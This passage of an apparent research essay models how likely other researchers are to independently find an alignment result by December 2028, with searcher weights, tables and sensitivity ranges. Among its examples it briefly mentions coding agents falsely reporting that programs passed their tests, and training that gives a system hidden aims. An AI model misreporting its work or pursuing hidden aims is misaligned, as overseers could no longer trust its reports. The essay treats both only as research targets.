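AI tools could make researchers' ideas more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 568 forecasting questions. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) tested parallel AI research agents with identical prompts and found that the agents' proposals concentrated on fewer distinct ideas. Ten copies of an agent therefore count as fewer than ten independent searchers.

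Searchers can fail on the same questions because the questions are hard, even if they don't think alike. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed test results from dozens of language models in one dataset and hundreds in another. Once they allowed for the difficulty of each question, much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared. But if the models in a dataset are all alike, any question they all fail looks hard, so it may not be possible to tell from the data whether difficulty or similarity explains the shared failures.

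This difference affects whom to count, because people with a different background add little if a problem is hard for everyone but may be the ones who succeed if the alignment field has a blind spot. In the case where capabilities researchers have a weight of 10%, suppose a blind spot has a 50% chance of stopping each population completely. The chance of finding the result within two years then falls from 99% to 49% if both populations have the same blind spot, or to 57% if their blind spots are independent.

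An estimate that already allows for unknown difficulty shouldn't automatically include a further discount for shared ideas. Both may describe the same failures.

### Missing prerequisites

More searchers also help little if they all lack something the result depends on, such as a model capable enough to show the behaviour. The finder of an existing result evidently had what was needed, but other researchers may not have had the same unreleased model or unpublished idea. If nobody has found the result yet, everyone may lack the prerequisite.

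Suppose there is a 40% chance that the other searchers will lack the prerequisite until after the deadline. Every chance in the first table is then multiplied by 0.6. The alignment field alone has a 20% chance, and adding capabilities researchers raises it to 21%, 33% or 59%, depending on their weight. Adding more searchers cannot raise it above 60%.

### A method that a product needs and a proof that it doesn't

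The same 60,000 capabilities researchers can have very different weights for different results. For example, customers would soon complain if nobody had a training method that stops coding agents from falsely reporting that a program passed its tests. But they wouldn't notice the lack of a proof that a certain kind of training can't give a much more capable system hidden aims.

A weight of 1 here means 50 hours a year at the skill of a typical alignment researcher, and r is still 1/3,000. For simplicity, we assume that an hour of such work is equally likely to solve either problem.

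For the training method, all 600 alignment researchers have a weight of 1. About 1,000 of the capabilities researchers adjust models' behaviour after initial training. They would each spend 100 hours a year on a fault like this, which gives them an attention of 2. Their skill is 1, since the work is close to what they already do. The other 59,000 would average half an hour each, which gives them an attention of 0.01, and their skill is 0.5.

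A count of 600 alignment researchers is far too high for the proof, because most of them run experiments. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists eight people at active groups in agent foundations, the mathematical study of how idealized agents reason, and four working on theory at the Alignment Research Center. Suppose a dozen such specialists remain after removing the finder. Each would spend 500 hours a year on the problem, ten times the typical amount, and other alignment researchers would spend none. Among the capabilities researchers, 60 have the right mathematical background and would spend 25 hours each, with a skill of 0.3. The others would spend an average of three minutes, with a skill of 0.03.

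| | Training method | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment field | 600 × 1 = 600 | 12 × 10 = 120 |
| Capabilities researchers closest to the problem | 1,000 × 2 × 1 = 2,000 | 60 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 9 |
| Other capabilities researchers | 59,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 295 | 59,940 × 0.001 × 0.03 ≈ 2 |
| Effective searchers | 2,895 | 131 |
| Chance within 2 years | 85% | 8.4% |
| Chance without capabilities researchers | 33% | 7.7% |
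| Expected delay | 1 year | 23 years |

The average weight of a capabilities researcher is 3.8% for the training method and about 0.02% for the proof. Using a weight of 1% for both would give a 55% chance that someone else finds the training method in time and a 38% chance for the proof. The 38% figure would be especially misleading, because almost nobody would be looking for the proof.

Most of the effective searchers in the first column come from 1,000 people, so counting the other 59,000 makes little difference. In the second column, the difference in the field's own contribution matters more than anything capabilities researchers do. A theorist who produced this proof would be hard to replace mainly because so few alignment researchers work on theory.

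### Common errors

Each error below leaves a sign readers can look for. The effects are for the first example with a two-year deadline, unless the table gives another deadline.

| Error | Sign that reveals it | Effect in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Treating every AI researcher as a full searcher | The estimate implies that people should have solved long-standing problems within weeks | The chance is almost 100% and the expected delay is 18 days |
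| Giving capabilities researchers no weight | The answer is the same whether or not a product needs the result | The chance stays at 33%, even if a weight of 1% or 10% would be right |
| Discounting twice for incentives | A separate factor for motivation appears beside an attention estimate that already reflects it | An extra factor of one tenth turns 55% into 36% |
| Using today's headcount for a later deadline | The deadline moves but the researcher-years per year don't | With a five-year deadline and 26% annual growth, the field's chance is 63% instead of 85% |
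| Reporting one number | Nobody can tell which assumption would change it | 63% could come from three very different weights or from a known weight of 1.5% |

The last row matters because a funder might act differently on the two versions of 63%. If the weight is known to be 1.5%, more research on it won't help. If it could be 0.1% or 10%, finding out which would move the chance to 36% or 99%, so the funder might want to investigate before making a large grant.

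Capabilities research may be growing faster than the alignment field. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* put the growth of capabilities research at 30% to 40% a year. If it keeps growing faster, the share of effective searchers from outside the alignment field will rise even if their weight doesn't.

In Cotton-Barratt's model, the effect of work done today depends on how many researchers are working on the problem when it is solved. An extra researcher-year now brings the solution forward by 1/R years, where R is the number of researcher-years spent on the problem in the year it is solved. If R is 600, the gain is about 15 hours. If the field grows from 600 by 26% a year and the problem is solved in five years, R is about 1,900 and the gain is less than five hours.

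A headcount leaves out AI systems, which are a larger complication. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that models, with varying levels of autonomy, solved over half of the research problems in a test called First Proof. In The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes two times when a model solved, at its first attempt, a problem he had spent considerable time on. Bergal's data end in 2020, so a rate estimated from them, which would give a typical open conjecture a 1.2% chance of a proof within two years, would be a poor guide to what mathematicians with such tools can do now.

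The supply of computing for these systems is also growing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the AI computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the effective number of searchers grew that fast from 600, the chance of finding the result within two years would be 68% rather than 33%. That is an extreme case, because companies use most of their computing for other things and copies of the same model tend to have similar ideas. A reasonable approach is to give AI agents their own row, with a low weight at first and a higher one near the deadline.

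### Reporting the result

A useful report states the question, the populations, their weights, a range for the answer, and the assumption that affects the answer most. The range should come from scenarios in which every input has a plausible value.

The calculation above is the middle case for the training method. In a low case, the 1,000 people closest to the problem each have an attention of 0.5 and a skill of 0.5, the other 59,000 each have a weight of 0.0005, and the chance is 44%. In a high case, the 1,000 each have an attention of 4 and a skill of 2, the others each have a weight of 0.02, and the chance is over 99%. If the three cases are equally likely, the average chance is 77%, lower than the middle case's 85%.

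Changing one input at a time, with the rest at their middle values, shows that the attention of the 1,000 matters most. Raising it from 0.5 to 4 moves the chance from 61% to 96%. Raising their skill from 0.5 to 2 moves the chance from 72% to 96%, and raising the attention of the other 59,000 from 0.001 to 0.02 moves it only from 83% to 88%.

The difficulty of the result matters as much as the attention of the 1,000. If the alignment field alone would take ten years instead of five, the chance is 62%, and if it would take two and a half years, the chance is 98%. With the model for unknown difficulty and the same limits as before, the chance is 56%.

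The main uncertainty for the proof is the number of specialists, since the list may have missed some. If there are 40 specialists instead of 12, the chance rises from 8% to 24%. If 300 capabilities researchers had the right background instead of 60, and each spent twice as many hours, it would rise only to 13%.

| | Training method | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| Question | If the finder's project had never started, would someone else have published an equally good method by December 2028? | If the finder had worked on something else, would someone else have published the proof by December 2028? |
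| Populations | 600 alignment researchers; 1,000 capabilities researchers close to the problem; 59,000 others | 12 to 40 specialists; 60 capabilities researchers with the right background; 59,940 others |
| Weights | 1; 2 (range 0.25 to 8); 0.005 (range 0.0005 to 0.02) | 10; 0.15; 0.00003 |
| Chance | 77% (range 44% to over 99%) | 16% if 12 and 40 specialists are equally likely (range 8% to 24%) |
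| What moves it most | Hours from the 1,000 closest capabilities researchers, and the difficulty of the result | The number of specialists |
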